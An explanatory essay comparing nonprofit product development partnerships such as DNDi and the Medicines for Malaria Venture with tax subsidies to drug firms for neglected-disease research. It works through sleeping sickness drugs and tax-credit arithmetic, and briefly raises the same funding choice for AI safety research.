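# Product development partnerships for neglected diseases, compared with subsidies to firms, and what they suggest for AI safety funding

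## What product development partnerships are and why they were founded

A product development partnership (PDP) is a nonprofit organization that uses money from governments and foundations to develop drugs, vaccines or diagnostic tests for diseases of the poor. PDPs work mostly on neglected diseases, such as malaria and sleeping sickness, which mainly affect people too poor for sales to repay the cost of developing new products. A PDP usually has no laboratories of its own. It decides which products it wants, assembles a portfolio of candidates, and contracts or partners with companies, universities and public institutes to do the research, which is why Vieira, Kimmitt and colleagues, in *Advancing Innovation and Access to Medicines*, call PDPs "system integrators". About two dozen PDPs appeared around the year 2000. The ones that come up most often are the International AIDS Vaccine Initiative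 (IAVI), the Medicines for Malaria Venture (MMV), the TB Alliance and the Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative (DNDi).

Governments can also support this research by covering part of drug companies' costs, for instance through a tax credit. The choice for public funders is whether their money does more for unprofitable research through a nonprofit developer or through a subsidy to a firm. The same choice has come up in AI safety research, where companies may also do less than the public would want. Governments and donors could pay nonprofits to do that research, or governments could give tax credits to the companies that train the most capable AI models.

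### Why firms leave some diseases alone

Developing a drug takes more than a decade, and most candidates fail. Medicines for Malaria Venture's *MMV 10th Anniversary Book* (2009) describes the stages for a malaria drug. Chemists first screen large collections of compounds for activity against the parasite and then modify the promising ones until they have the properties of a medicine, which takes three to six years. In preclinical development, which takes about a year and a half, researchers test the compound for toxicity in the laboratory and in animals, and study whether it can be manufactured cheaply. Phase 1 tests safety by giving rising doses to a small group of healthy volunteers. Phase 2 tests whether the drug works in patients and at what dose, and lasts a year or two. Phase 3 is a large randomized trial against the best existing treatment and takes about three years. Registration,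 in which the developer submits all its data to a regulator, adds another year. MMV puts the whole process at 13 to 15 years, slightly more than the sum of the separate stages.

The loss of candidates during development is called attrition, and it can happen late. Dacart, a combination drug for malaria, completed its Phase 3 studies before its developers dropped it in 2008 because it destroyed red blood cells in patients with a particular enzyme deficiency.

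A company that lives by sales has to earn back the cost of the failures as well as the successes. Some invented numbers show what follows from that. Say a company spends $40 million on the average candidate and one candidate in ten reaches patients, so that each successful drug has really cost $400 million. If the drug treats a heart condition in rich countries, perhaps 500,000 people a year buy it at $1,000 above the cost of manufacture, and ten years of sales under patent bring in $5 billion. Now suppose instead that the drug cures a parasitic infection in 5 million people a year, whose families or health ministries can pay only $1 above the cost of manufacture. Ten years of sales bring in $50 million, and the company is $350 million short on a drug that reaches ten times as many people. It would need $8 a patient to break even. That is very little for a cure, but these patients don't have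 it. (The true gap would be wider still, because the company spends the money years before the first sale and could have earned a return on it elsewhere.)

Patents don't solve this, because the temporary monopoly they grant is worth little to a company when buyers can pay almost nothing.

The economist Michael Kremer argued in *On how to improve world health* (2004) that governments add to the problem poverty creates. Once a company has spent money on research, governments often use their power as regulators, main buyers and judges of patent rights to push the price down. A new vaccine also benefits people in other countries, so no single country has a reason to offer a higher price. Companies expect this and don't invest. Most vaccines sold in poor countries cost pennies a dose, which Kremer elsewhere called a tiny fraction of their value to society. Economists call this a market failure,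 because the research would be worth more to people than it costs, yet no company has a reason to do it. By Kremer's count, 13 of the 1,233 drugs licensed worldwide between 1975 and 1997 were for tropical diseases.

### Paying for research and paying for results

Outsiders can change a company's financial incentives in two broad ways. Push funding, such as grants and tax credits, pays for research as it happens, whatever the result. A pull incentive, such as a prize, a saleable voucher or a promise to buy, pays only for a successful product. Kremer proposed a pull incentive in which sponsors would guarantee $15 for each of the first 200 million people immunized with a malaria vaccine, and would owe nothing if no vaccine was developed.

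A research tax credit cuts a firm's tax bill by a set share of its qualifying research spending. A volume credit counts all of that spending, while an incremental credit counts only the part above a baseline, such as what the firm spent in earlier years. In the invented example, a volume credit of 25 percent would lower the cost of the parasite drug from $400 million to $300 million. The company would still lose $250 million, so it would not start. It would need a credit of almost 90 percent to break even. A modest credit could change the decision for a drug that was already close to breaking even. The firm must also owe tax to use the credit. *To Push or To Pull?*, a paper on antimicrobial drugs, notes that start-ups typically owe no income tax and suggests that incentives tied to payroll might suit them better.

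Additionality is the share of subsidized work that would not have happened without the subsidy. If a company claims a credit for a trial it would have run anyway, the additionality is zero, even if the trial is good. The same test applies to nonprofits. In a briefing, the TB Alliance credits PDPs with speeding up products that "may not otherwise have been created". The "may" is important because nobody can observe what would have happened without the partnerships.

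Companies often give a partnership staff time, compounds, data or manufacturing instead of cash. *Enabling product development partnerships to bring forward the next generation of health technologies* (So, Woo and Helble) notes that these in-kind contributions can be hard to value and that the contracts behind them may not be public. This makes it difficult to work out what a PDP's drug cost.

PDPs and tax credits are both push programs, because the public pays before anyone knows whether the drug works. Kremer counted IAVI as a push program, and *Market Failure and the Poverty of New Drugs in Maternal Health* lists MMV, the TB Alliance and DNDi as push programs alongside tax incentives. The two approaches differ in who picks the project. A company claiming a tax credit picks its own project and the government pays its share of whatever qualifies, whereas in a PDP the project is picked by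 a nonprofit with a health goal, which brings in the company as a partner or contractor.

Pull incentives are the alternative to both partnerships and subsidies to firms, but funders have rarely used them for neglected diseases. *Pull me – push you?* (2024) treats this as a puzzle. Almost all research on neglected diseases relies on push funding, while the main incentive elsewhere, especially for clinical trials, is the prospect of sales, which is a pull. If push funding works better, it is odd that hardly anyone uses it to bring drugs for rich countries to market.

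### From Bellagio to DNDi

In March 1994 the Rockefeller Foundation brought 24 people from 12 countries to its conference center in Bellagio, Italy, to ask why HIV vaccine development was so slow. They included vaccine developers, public health specialists and people from industry. The meeting's report, *Accelerating the Development of Preventive HIV Vaccines for the World* (Rowley and Berkley, 1994), is the closest thing the PDPs have to a founding document.

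It reported that in 1993 the world spent over $5 billion on health care for people with HIV and less than $160 million on vaccine research, of which companies contributed under $25 million. More than 90 percent of new infections were in developing countries, yet every vaccine type then in human trials was based on subtype B of the virus, the main subtype in North America and Europe. Companies invested little because nobody could promise that a vaccine was possible, lawsuits over side effects were a real prospect, and the rich-country market looked small. Rowley and Berkley estimated that fewer than 5 million courses would cover all the sexually active gay men and injecting drug users in the developed world. In sub-Saharan Africa outside South Africa, total spending on health care was $13.50 per person a year.

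The people at Bellagio considered subsidies to firms, and their list of possible incentives includes grants, tax credits and guaranteed purchase of the vaccine. But their main recommendation was a new body, a small secretariat with an international scientific committee, which would do no research itself and would contract it out to companies, universities and government laboratories. They argued, among other things, that most public research money at the time went to proposals researchers had thought up themselves, which is a good way to get discoveries but not necessarily a particular product. They saw no need to choose strictly between the two approaches, since the new body might itself pay vaccine companies to take particular steps.

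IAVI came out of this in 1996. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center's *An Alarming New Illness Emerges*, the Rockefeller Foundation housed it at first and gave it $2.5 million. Seth Berkley, the epidemiologist who had proposed the Bellagio meeting, became its chief executive. Its task was to develop a vaccine suited to the countries where most people were catching the virus. IAVI's *Our Story* acknowledges that there is still no such vaccine. The Bellagio group had wanted a body with a finite lifespan, but IAVI has grown to more than 170 employees, according to So and colleagues, and has moved into tuberculosis, Marburg virus and other diseases. Its history is a warning about the whole model, because public money can remove the commercial obstacle to a product without removing the scientific one.

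The next partnership was for malaria, where drugs existed but the parasite was becoming resistant to them. According to Robert Ridley, the first acting chief executive of the Medicines for Malaria Venture (MMV), rising costs and poor sales prospects had driven most research-based companies out of tropical diseases. The public sector still paid for basic science but lacked the expertise and resources to turn it into a registered medicine. MMV grew out of several years of talks between the World Health Organization (WHO) and the drug industry's international federation. It opened in November 1999 with $4 million from the Swiss, British and Dutch governments, the World Bank and the Rockefeller Foundation. It aimed to produce one new antimalarial every five years, a pace that Ridley tied to how quickly resistance develops. From 101 applications in its first round, MMV chose three main projects,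 each with a large drug company as a partner.

MMV began inside TDR, the WHO-based research program on tropical diseases. According to *Two Years after the Fourth External Review*, TDR was running about 15 product development activities by 2000, and many were chronically short of money. Its managers concluded that separate, dedicated organizations would do better, and TDR helped set up several, including the TB Alliance and DNDi.

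The TB Alliance grew out of a meeting that the Rockefeller Foundation convened in Cape Town in February 2000. The co-sponsors included the Gates Foundation, the Wellcome Trust, the US National Institutes of Health and the British government's development department. The declaration of the Working Alliance for TB Drug Development (2000) states that no new tuberculosis drug had appeared in decades. Treatment took at least six months, many patients stopped early, and resistant strains emerged as a result, so the founders wanted a drug that would shorten treatment. TB Alliance's *Who we are* adds that no tuberculosis drug was in clinical development at the time. That September, the Gates Foundation committed $25 million over five years, according to its *TB Alliance* (2000) grant record.

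The lack of a market explains the neglect of tuberculosis less well than that of the other diseases. The same declaration argued that there was money to earn, with about 10 million patients a year and an average drug cost of $50 each, or $500 million a year in total. Yet companies had brought out nothing new in decades. Perhaps they doubted that a newcomer would earn much of that money, and Kremer's point about governments and prices would give them reason to.

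DNDi, launched in 2003, began with Médecins Sans Frontières, the medical aid organization, which put part of its 1999 Nobel Peace Prize money into exploring a nonprofit way to develop drugs. It then joined with public research bodies from India, Brazil, Kenya and France and the Malaysian health ministry, with TDR taking part. DNDi's *15 Years of Needs-Driven Innovation for Access* traces the idea to the frustration of clinicians whose medicines were toxic, ineffective or unaffordable, or did not exist. For example, doctors treated sleeping sickness, a lethal disease, with melarsoprol, an arsenic derivative that, as Vieira and colleagues report, killed one in twenty of the patients who received it. Unlike MMV, which worked on one disease, DNDi set out to cover several that had even less commercial appeal.

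### How a partnership differs from its neighbors

Other organizations also fund work on these diseases, but they operate differently from PDPs, which matters when comparing results. A grant-making fund chooses among proposals and then largely leaves the grantee to do the work. A PDP starts from the product it wants and manages its projects as a portfolio, which includes stopping some of them. Medicines for Malaria Venture, for example, ended seven projects in 2006.

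A contract research company runs trials or tests on someone else's product for a fee. MMV hired one, MDS Pharma Services, for the Phase 3 study of Eurartesim, its combination drug for malaria. MMV and its partners still chose the disease and bore the risk that the drug would fail.

The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria pays for countries to obtain medicines that already exist. *Product Development Partnerships*, a review of work on sleeping sickness, distinguishes partnerships that widen access to existing products from those that develop new ones. This distinction has blurred somewhat, because a new drug helps only if it reaches patients. MMV, for example, created a department for access and delivery in 2006. A large purchaser can also help a PDP by giving manufacturers a reason to produce a drug once it has been developed.

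Finally, a drug company's donation programme gives away a medicine the company already has. The company decides how much to give and for how long, and patients may benefit a great deal. But donating more melarsoprol for sleeping sickness in 2003 would still have meant treating people with an arsenic-based drug.

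## The case for nonprofit developers and how they work

To replace a drug like melarsoprol, a PDP has to decide what a better drug would look like, find a compound, take it through trials and arrange for somebody to make it. DNDi and its partners have now done this three times for sleeping sickness, and each treatment was easier to take than the one before.

### How a partnership develops a drug

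A PDP starts by writing a target product profile, a list of the properties the finished medicine must have. DNDi's profiles cover which patients the drug is for, how well it must work, which side effects are acceptable, how patients take it and for how long, how well it keeps in storage, and what it may cost. Even a drug that cures every patient can fail the profile if it needs refrigeration. Drug companies write such profiles too. DNDi writes its own with doctors, disease program managers and, where possible, patients from the countries concerned, and it asks whether patients or their health service could afford the drug.

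Catanzaro (2026), in *Bala de plata contra la enfermedad del sueño*, quotes DNDi's director, Luis Pizarro, as saying that the ideal drug for sleeping sickness would be a single-dose pill that works on every form of the disease. The parasite lives in the blood at first and later enters the brain, and doctors have often had to draw fluid from the patient's spine to find out the stage and choose a treatment. A drug that works at both stages makes that test unnecessary. A pill also removes the need for an infusion and a nurse to give it, and a single dose removes the need for a hospital stay.

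The next step is to find a compound. DNDi groups its projects by how long it expects them to take: one to three years to register an existing treatment in more countries, three to five to combine or reformulate known drugs, and six to 15 to develop a new chemical entity, meaning a drug whose active molecule no regulator has approved before. To find new chemical entities, scientists test large collections of compounds, many borrowed from drug companies, to see which harm the parasite. DNDi had screened more than 4 million compounds by 2019.

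A PDP needs partners for most of this work. In 2025 DNDi worked with 212 institutions in 47 countries, and these partners had two and a half people on its projects for each DNDi staff member, according to DNDi's *Innovation is Hope* (2026). Bernard Pécoul, Pizarro's predecessor as director, told Health Policy Watch, in *Eight New Treatments For World's Most Neglected Diseases*, that thinking about access from the beginning influences which partners and drug candidates DNDi picks. A company with an excellent compound may be the wrong partner if it has no interest in selling it cheaply.

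The PDP reviews its candidates as results come in and decides which to continue. At DNDi, a committee of outside scientists and doctors recommends which to continue, and the board decides. The committee is independent of both the board and the project managers.

Some invented numbers show why stopping matters so much. Say a PDP has ten candidates, a Phase 2 trial costs $10 million, a Phase 3 trial costs $40 million, and three of the ten drugs work. Taking all ten through both phases would cost $500 million. If the PDP stops the seven failures after Phase 2, it spends $220 million and ends up with the same three drugs. (Real Phase 2 results are murkier than this, and a PDP that stops too readily will throw away a good drug.)

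It helps to decide what counts as failure before anyone has results to be attached to. *Safety and efficacy of oral fexinidazole in children* describes a trial of fexinidazole, DNDi's second sleeping sickness treatment, in Congolese children aged 6 to 14. The researchers decided in advance that they would accept a success rate above 80 percent a year after treatment and aim for 92 percent. DNDi also tried fexinidazole against visceral leishmaniasis, another parasitic disease, but stopped a trial in Sudan when the drug did not keep patients free of the parasite.

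The later trials have to be held where the patients are, which for sleeping sickness means district hospitals in remote parts of central Africa. This is slow and often involves training staff and improving the hospitals first. It also means that the affected countries do part of the work. *Oral fexinidazole for stage 1 or early stage 2* (Mesu, Kalonji and colleagues, 2021) lists among its affiliations the Congolese health ministry, the national sleeping sickness program and several provincial hospitals, alongside DNDi and a Swiss research institute.

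Registering a drug can be difficult when the countries that need it have small regulators and the disease is absent from countries with large ones. The European Medicines Agency reviews medicines meant for use outside the European Union through a procedure called EU-M4all. DNDi explains that WHO disease experts and regulators from affected countries take part in the review, and that the agency's opinion then supports national approvals and changes to WHO's treatment guidelines. DNDi still counts regulatory delays among its difficulties.

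Finally, somebody has to make the drug for as long as people need it. PDPs don't own factories, so a company takes over manufacture and supply, ideally under terms agreed years earlier. Health workers also have to learn to use the drug, and somebody has to watch for rare side effects. In 2025 DNDi had 14 projects in this last phase and another 33 in research and development.

### Fexinidazole

DNDi's first sleeping sickness treatment, in 2009, was NECT, a combination of two existing drugs, nifurtimox and eflornithine. It was far safer than melarsoprol, but patients needed repeated infusions in a hospital, and many lived far from one.

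The German company Hoechst, which later became part of Sanofi, had worked on fexinidazole decades earlier and dropped it. DNDi and its partners rediscovered it in 2005 while looking through a family of chemicals known to kill parasites. DNDi led the laboratory and clinical work. Sanofi joined in 2009 and worked out how to produce the drug at scale, prepared the application to regulators and made the tablets.

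Mesu and colleagues published the main trial in *The Lancet* in 2018. Between 2012 and 2016, they recruited 394 people with late-stage disease at treatment centers in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) and the Central African Republic. According to *Efficacy and Toxicity of Fexinidazole and Nifurtimox Plus Eflornithine*, a systematic review, they randomly assigned 264 to fexinidazole and 130 to NECT. Treatment lasted ten days in both groups. They then followed the patients for 18 months, partly by taking more samples of spinal fluid, because the parasite can come back long after a patient seems well.

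*2018 in review* reports that NECT worked better, with treatment successful at 18 months in 97.6 percent of patients, compared with 91.2 percent on fexinidazole. The trial still succeeded because it was a non-inferiority trial, in which researchers decide beforehand how much worse a new drug may be and still be worth having for its other advantages. WHO considered the difference in success rates acceptable. Treatment caused side effects in 81 percent of patients on fexinidazole and 79 percent on NECT, and caused none of the deaths in the trial.

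Fexinidazole fails in about 9 percent of patients, while the existing treatment, NECT, fails in between 2 and 3 percent. Whether it was right to accept fexinidazole depends on how many people each drug can reach. On the trial's figures, fexinidazole cures as many people as NECT if it reaches 7 percent more patients (97.6 divided by 91.2 is 1.07). That seems easy to achieve, because fexinidazole is a pill and NECT requires an infusion. But the calculation assumes that patients who take the pills at home do as well as patients in a trial, and they might forget doses or vomit them up. It also applies the same cure rates to all patients, although fexinidazole did worse in severe disease, where NECT remains the better choice.

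Later studies addressed some of these questions. Mesu and colleagues' 2021 study covered 230 patients with early or less advanced disease. Another, *Effectiveness and safety of fexinidazole for gambiense human African trypanosomiasis*, included pregnant and breastfeeding women, whom earlier trials had left out, and let some patients take the drug at home with a caregiver's help.

The European Medicines Agency gave fexinidazole a positive opinion in November 2018. The US Food and Drug Administration approved it in July 2021, according to *Current Treatments to Control African Trypanosomiasis and One Health Perspective*, and the approval came with a voucher, which DNDi could sell, for faster review of another drug. Fexinidazole was the first all-pill treatment for sleeping sickness and DNDi's first new chemical entity, but it only partly met Pizarro's ideal. NPR's *A new drug could be the beginning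 of the end* (2026) lists nausea, vomiting and disturbed heart rhythm among its side effects, which patients have to endure for ten days.

### Acoziborole

While fexinidazole was still in development, DNDi was also working on acoziborole, a drug that would come closer to the profile. Patients take it as a single dose of three tablets. It began as a compound in the chemical library of Anacor Pharmaceuticals, a US company that Pfizer later bought. Chemists at the research company Scynexis and at Pace University improved the compound, and DNDi selected the result for development. DNDi tested its safety in France, the UK and Malaysia, then gave it to patients in the DRC and Guinea, with Sanofi as its industrial partner.

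In the main study, which had only about 200 patients, doctors considered more than 95 percent of them cured 18 months later, according to AP's *New sleeping sickness pill gets nod* (2026). Every patient received acoziborole, so the study had no comparison group and is weaker evidence than a randomized trial would have been. The result is still fairly convincing because sleeping sickness almost always kills people who go without treatment.

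| | NECT | Fexinidazole | Acoziborole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Infusions and tablets | Tablets | Tablets |
| Length of treatment | 10 days | 10 days | One dose |
| Treatment success at 18 months | 97.6% | 91.2% | Over 95% |
| Patients behind that figure | Late stage, randomized trial | Late stage, randomized trial | Both stages, no comparison group |

The success rates in the first two columns come from the same trial. The third comes from a different study with a different mix of patients, so comparing the rates doesn't establish that acoziborole cures more people than fexinidazole or fewer than NECT.

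The European Medicines Agency's committee backed acoziborole in February 2026, and in June DNDi announced that the DRC had approved it for both stages of the disease in patients aged 12 and over who weigh at least 40 kilograms. Sanofi holds the marketing authorization and will donate the drug to WHO, so patients will pay nothing. By November the DRC was preparing to use it. allAfrica's *Congo-Kinshasa* (2026) reports that 150 doctors, nurses and laboratory technicians from 50 health facilities had finished a three-day, DNDi-supported course on finding eligible patients, giving the drug and following up on side effects.

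The DRC's approval of acoziborole leaves out younger children, though DNDi has run a trial in children aged 1 to 14. The approval also covers only the gambiense form of the disease, which causes more than nine in ten cases. A second form, rhodesiense, occurs in East Africa. Kaiser (2026), in *Winning the endgame against sleeping sickness*, found that acoziborole killed several rhodesiense strains in the laboratory and expects it to work in patients, but this still needs testing in people. Monica Mugnier, a sleeping sickness researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told AP that she welcomed the drug but cautioned that scientists still don't fully know where the parasite is hiding.

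### How the Medicines for Malaria Venture works differently

MMV follows the same steps but relies more on large drug companies. DNDi ran the main trials of its sleeping sickness drugs, and Sanofi handled the industrial work. In many MMV projects, the company discovers the compound, leads the trials and applies for approval, while MMV provides money and knowledge of malaria and helps decide what the product should be. Much like DNDi, MMV has a committee of outside scientists that reviews its projects every year and recommends which ones to keep. But MMV's committee often has to judge work that a company is doing in its own laboratories.

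MMV's newest antimalarial, GanLum, combines ganaplacide, a new compound from Novartis's laboratories, with a once-daily form of lumefantrine, an established malaria drug. In November 2025 Novartis announced that GanLum had cured 97.4 percent of patients in a Phase 3 trial, against 94.0 percent for Coartem, the company's standard treatment. The trial included 1,688 adults and children in 12 African countries, and Novartis said it would apply for approval. Malaria has far more patients than sleeping sickness and has international buyers such as the Global Fund, so a large company has more reason to take the lead. This makes it harder to tell what MMV's money added, because Novartis might have done some of the work anyway.

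### The argument for funding nonprofit developers

People who argue for PDPs often run them or founded them. For example, the MSF Access Campaign praised DNDi as an experiment in a different kind of research, but MSF helped create DNDi. Because of these ties, it's worth examining each of the argument's four premises.

**PDPs can choose projects based on patients' needs.** A subsidized company will tend to pick projects whose results it can sell. A PDP can start from the patients who lack a treatment, using a target product profile to do so.

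Sceptics can reply that a PDP has customers too, its donors, and that donors may prefer a disease that makes a good story. DNDi's record seems to support them, since one might expect more new treatments for Chagas disease than for sleeping sickness if need alone decided. About 8 million people have Chagas disease, which can destroy the heart, and DNDi has no new drug for them after two decades of searching. Doctors reported fewer than 600 cases of the gambiense form of sleeping sickness in 2024, and DNDi has delivered three successive treatments for it.

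DNDi's supporters can reasonably reply that sleeping sickness was far more common when the work on it began, and that many patients were going undiagnosed. The disease is also nearly always fatal and might be eliminated. DNDi did look for a Chagas drug, but the science has been harder. DNDi also tries to limit donors' influence by capping each donor's share of its funds at 25 percent. The cap prevents one donor from dictating the portfolio, but it would do less if most donors wanted the same thing. The premise holds up reasonably well if it means that need determines which diseases a PDP considers, and scientific feasibility then determines which of them get a drug.

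**Funding a portfolio of candidates spreads the risk of failure.** Suppose each candidate independently has a one in ten chance of becoming a medicine. A donor who funds one candidate will get nothing nine times out of ten. With ten candidates, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent, and with 20 it is about 88 percent.

That arithmetic works only if the candidates fail independently, and often they don't. Acoziborole and AN2-502998, a compound that DNDi and the company AN2 Therapeutics plan to test against Chagas disease, belong to the same chemical family and attack the same target in the parasite. Novartis's LXE408 is in trials for both leishmaniasis and Chagas. An unexpected side effect in patients on one of these drugs could threaten two projects at once. In the extreme case, where all ten candidates succeed or fail together, the chance of a medicine is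 back to one in ten.

The projects also share a budget, so a large enough cut would hurt every candidate, however different their chemistry. DNDi's spending fell from €65.7 million in 2024, as reported in its *Solidarity in Science*, to €52.9 million in 2025, and its active trials fell from 16 to 13. The lower spending may not explain the drop in trials, since trials end for many reasons.

A donor could also spread the risk by making ten separate grants, but supporters of PDPs would say that most of the benefit comes from moving money between projects as results arrive. If two candidates fail in Phase 2, a PDP can put their budgets into a third. Separate grantees have little reason to give money back so that a rival can have it, and few donors employ enough drug developers to judge when they should. This argument for PDPs is therefore an argument for expert management, and it depends on how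 good the managers are. Linked projects can also help, since success against one parasite is a reason to try the same target in another.

**Public money buys rights over price and supply.** A PDP that pays for part of the research can ask for conditions in return, such as a low price or permission for other manufacturers to make the drug. A tax credit usually has no such conditions, although a government could attach them. For example, DNDi developed the hepatitis C drug ravidasvir with two companies that had agreed early on to affordable access. Malaysia approved it in 2021 for use with another drug, at $300 to $500 a course. Similar treatments had cost nearly $100,000 in some countries.

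The strength of these rights depends on the PDP's bargaining position. DNDi concedes that negotiations become more complex when other companies are competing in the field, or when talks begin late in a drug's development. Even a strong contract helps little if only one company is willing to make the product. Patients will get acoziborole free because Sanofi has promised to donate it, but this leaves them relying on the company's goodwill.

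Asking for too much openness can also put investors off. In the COVID Moonshot project, chemists around the world submitted more than 18,000 ideas for antiviral drugs, and the project published every result without patents. DNDi reports that no manufacturer or funder wanted to pay to develop the compounds because nobody owned them, and they feared that a competitor would patent a slightly altered version and take control of the market. DNDi and its partners then patented one compound that grew out of the project, claiming only as much as they needed to stop anyone else from monopolizing it, and offered open licenses to manufacturers. The compound has not yet reached human trials, so nobody knows whether manufacturers will come forward.

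Supporters of PDPs can reply that a weak bargaining position is still better than none. That seems right if the alternative is an unconditional subsidy, but less obviously so if the subsidy comes with conditions on price. In that case, supporters would have to argue that a PDP negotiates better terms than a government could.

A PDP can end a project at any review, so its funder can stop paying when a candidate fails. With a tax credit, the government keeps paying for as long as the company continues the work.

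This premise is the weakest as it stands. The PDP, rather than its donors, usually decides whether to stop a drug. DNDi asks for unrestricted money so that it can make these choices itself. A government that gives such money can stop funding DNDi, but it can't stop a particular drug. A PDP also has reasons to be slow to end a project, since its staff may have spent ten years on a compound and a full pipeline looks good to donors. But a company with a 25 percent tax credit still pays three-quarters of the bill, which gives it a strong motive to drop a drug that isn't working.

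Supporters can point to the independent committee and to success thresholds fixed in advance, but the history of fexinidazole is a better reply. Companies stop projects quickly, but for commercial as well as scientific reasons. DNDi says one of the main gaps it was set up to fill is that promising candidates never enter clinical trials because of a company's strategy. Fexinidazole sat unused for years and then cured more than 90 percent of the patients who took it in the main trial. A company's readiness to stop projects protects public money only if the drugs it stops are ineffective, and for diseases without a market it will often stop effective ones.

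## The case for subsidizing firms

If companies abandon effective drugs because patients can't pay for them, a government could leave the research to the companies and lower the cost of that research. People who favor this approach mostly agree with the founders of the PDPs about the problem, but doubt that solving it takes a new kind of organization.

### What firms can offer

Drug companies already have most of what they need to develop a drug. They own large collections of compounds, employ chemists and toxicologists, run factories, and know what regulators require. PDPs rely on all of this too, as DNDi relied on Sanofi to manufacture fexinidazole. On this view, a PDP adds salaries, contracts and negotiations to work that a company could do by itself if it had a reason to.

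A tax credit also spares officials from choosing projects. They have to define what counts as research, but the company judges whether a particular compound is promising, and it loses most of the money if it is wrong. The UK government's note *Research and Development Tax Relief* gives the standard economic argument for such a subsidy. Companies do too little research because some of the benefits go to the wider economy, so making it cheaper should lead them to do more.

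Finally, a tax credit lets many companies compete. Often just one or two PDPs work on a given disease, so if their scientific advisers dislike an approach, its inventor may have no one else to ask for funding. When the government wrote that note, about 8,750 companies a year were claiming the UK's general research relief, and none had to persuade a committee first.

A general credit doesn't favor neglected diseases. In the earlier invented example, the heart drug earned $4.6 billion after development costs and the parasite drug lost $350 million. A 25 percent credit on all research improves both results by $100 million. The company's chemists can work on only one of the drugs at a time, so it still chooses the heart drug.

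A government can deal with this by limiting the credit to certain diseases. Companies still choose the compounds, which keeps much of the appeal of the original idea. But officials have to check which research qualifies, because companies gain by describing their ordinary research as research on a listed disease.

It can also be hard to find out what the public got for its money. According to the National Audit Office's *Tax measures to encourage economic growth* (2024), the UK had 341 tax reliefs with social or economic goals and had evaluated 25 of them since 2015. In the US, a 2017 Senate proposal would have made public the name of every company claiming the tax credit for rare disease drugs, along with the amount, the drug and the disease. Love's *Proposals for Reforms* (2026) blames industry lobbying for the removal of this provision from the bill. Love works for Knowledge Ecology International,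 a group that campaigns for cheaper medicines, but the complaint seems fair. A company's contract with a PDP may also be secret, but the PDP knows which drug it is paying for.

### Why rewards for results are a different argument

Some of the best arguments for relying on firms are arguments for pull incentives. Kremer and the economist Rachel Glennerster argue that applicants for research grants have a reason to overstate their chances of success, and that the funder usually knows less than they do. If a government pays only for a product that works, the developer bears the risk of failure, and developers with poor prospects have a reason to stay away.

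Suppose a trial costs $40 million, and a company tells a funder that its drug has a 20 percent chance of success while privately believing the chance is 2 percent. If a grant covers the whole trial, the company loses nothing by going ahead. If the funder instead offers $400 million for a successful drug and nothing for a failure, the reward is worth $8 million on average at a 2 percent chance, so the company would expect to lose money on the trial. At a 20 percent chance, the reward is worth $80 million on average, and the trial makes sense.

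With a 25 percent tax credit, the company still pays $30 million of its own money for the trial, so it has little reason to fool itself or anyone else about a bad drug. But the credit doesn't reward success, so if the patients can't pay, the company bears most of the risk of failure and earns nothing even from a good drug.

Kremer's other worry about push funding applies directly to tax credits. Yin (2006) explains in *Do Market Incentives Generate Innovation or Balkanization* that officials can't observe how hard a company is working on a project, so the company can claim the subsidy while putting its effort into something more lucrative. This worry also counts against PDPs, which apply for grants and know more about their drugs than their donors do. Supporters of tax credits therefore can't use Kremer and Glennerster's argument against PDPs without also arguing against tax credits.

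Evidence that pull incentives work doesn't show that tax credits work either. Zhao (2025) studied a law that roughly doubled the period for which makers of certain antibiotics were free from competition, and found that research increased at several stages, from patents to Phase 3 trials. A longer monopoly is a reward for results, because a company has to bring a drug to market before it can benefit. It is also only worth having if somebody buys the drug. (The same goes for priority review vouchers, which the US awards when it approves a drug for a listed disease, except that the buyer there is another drug company.)

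A sponsor can act as the missing buyer by promising in advance to purchase a product, but it has to know how much to promise. *Can innovative models close financing gaps for neglected disease R&D?* (Ravelo, 2025) reports on a study of South and Southeast Asia that suggests a purchase commitment for dengue drugs. For leptospirosis, a bacterial infection that kills nearly 60,000 people a year, the study suggests a PDP instead, because PDPs suit diseases for which nobody can forecast demand well.

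### What a volume credit buys

Suppose a firm would spend $100 million on research without a subsidy, and the government introduces a 25 percent volume credit. A dollar of research now costs the firm 75 cents. How much more research it does depends on its elasticity, or how strongly its spending responds to the price. An elasticity of 1 means that a 1 percent fall in the price raises spending by about 1 percent, and an elasticity of 0 means that the price has no effect on spending.

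If the elasticity, *e*, is the same at every price, the firm's spending in millions of dollars is 100 × 0.75⁻ᵉ. The treasury pays a quarter of that.

| Elasticity | Research spending | Cost to the treasury | Extra research | Extra research per public dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $133.3 million | $33.3 million | $33.3 million | $1.00 |
| 0.5 | $115.5 million | $28.9 million | $15.5 million | $0.54 |
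| 0 | $100 million | $25 million | $0 | $0 |

At an elasticity of 1, the public gets a dollar of extra research for each dollar it pays. The firm still spends $100 million of its own money, and the treasury pays for the rest. The firm would have done three-quarters of the subsidized research anyway, so additionality is only 25 percent, but the treasury also pays only a quarter of the bill.

At 0.5, the firm's own spending drops to $86.6 million. Nearly half of the public money has replaced money that the firm would have spent itself. At zero, all of it has. (An incremental credit would avoid paying for much of the original $100 million, provided officials could work out what the firm would have spent.)

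A dollar given to a PDP buys about a dollar of research, as long as it doesn't lead another donor to give less. So a volume credit buys more research per public dollar only if the elasticity is above 1, or if firms do the research more efficiently or choose better projects. Yin notes that US studies consistently find that firms spend more on research when tax credits make it cheaper. But those studies measure total research spending, and some of the increase could be existing work that firms relabeled as research.

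The formula has a more serious problem for neglected diseases, because it multiplies what the firm already spends. If a firm spends nothing on sleeping sickness, the formula predicts that it will still spend nothing, whatever the elasticity. In reality, a large enough credit would persuade some firm to start, but for the invented parasite drug the credit had to cover almost 90 percent of the cost. A government paying that much will probably want to choose the drug.

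### The UK's Vaccines Research Relief

The UK has tested a tax subsidy for three neglected diseases. Vaccines Research Relief covered company spending from 22 April 2003 on research into vaccines and medicines for HIV/AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. Only research on strains common in the developing world qualified, which was sensible because HIV vaccine developers had neglected those strains.

The relief was a deduction from taxable profit, so it was worth much less than a credit of the same percentage. It came on top of the UK's general relief for research. HMRC's *Corporate Intangibles Research and Development Manual*, written for the UK tax authority's staff, gives the example of a large company that spends £4 million on a malaria treatment. The company deducts the £4 million as an ordinary cost, another £1 million under the general relief, and another £2 million, or 50 percent of its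 spending, under the vaccine relief. Corporation tax was 30 percent at the time, so the vaccine relief saved the company £600,000, or 15 percent of its spending. The two reliefs together saved it 22.5 percent, close to the 25 percent credit in the calculation above.

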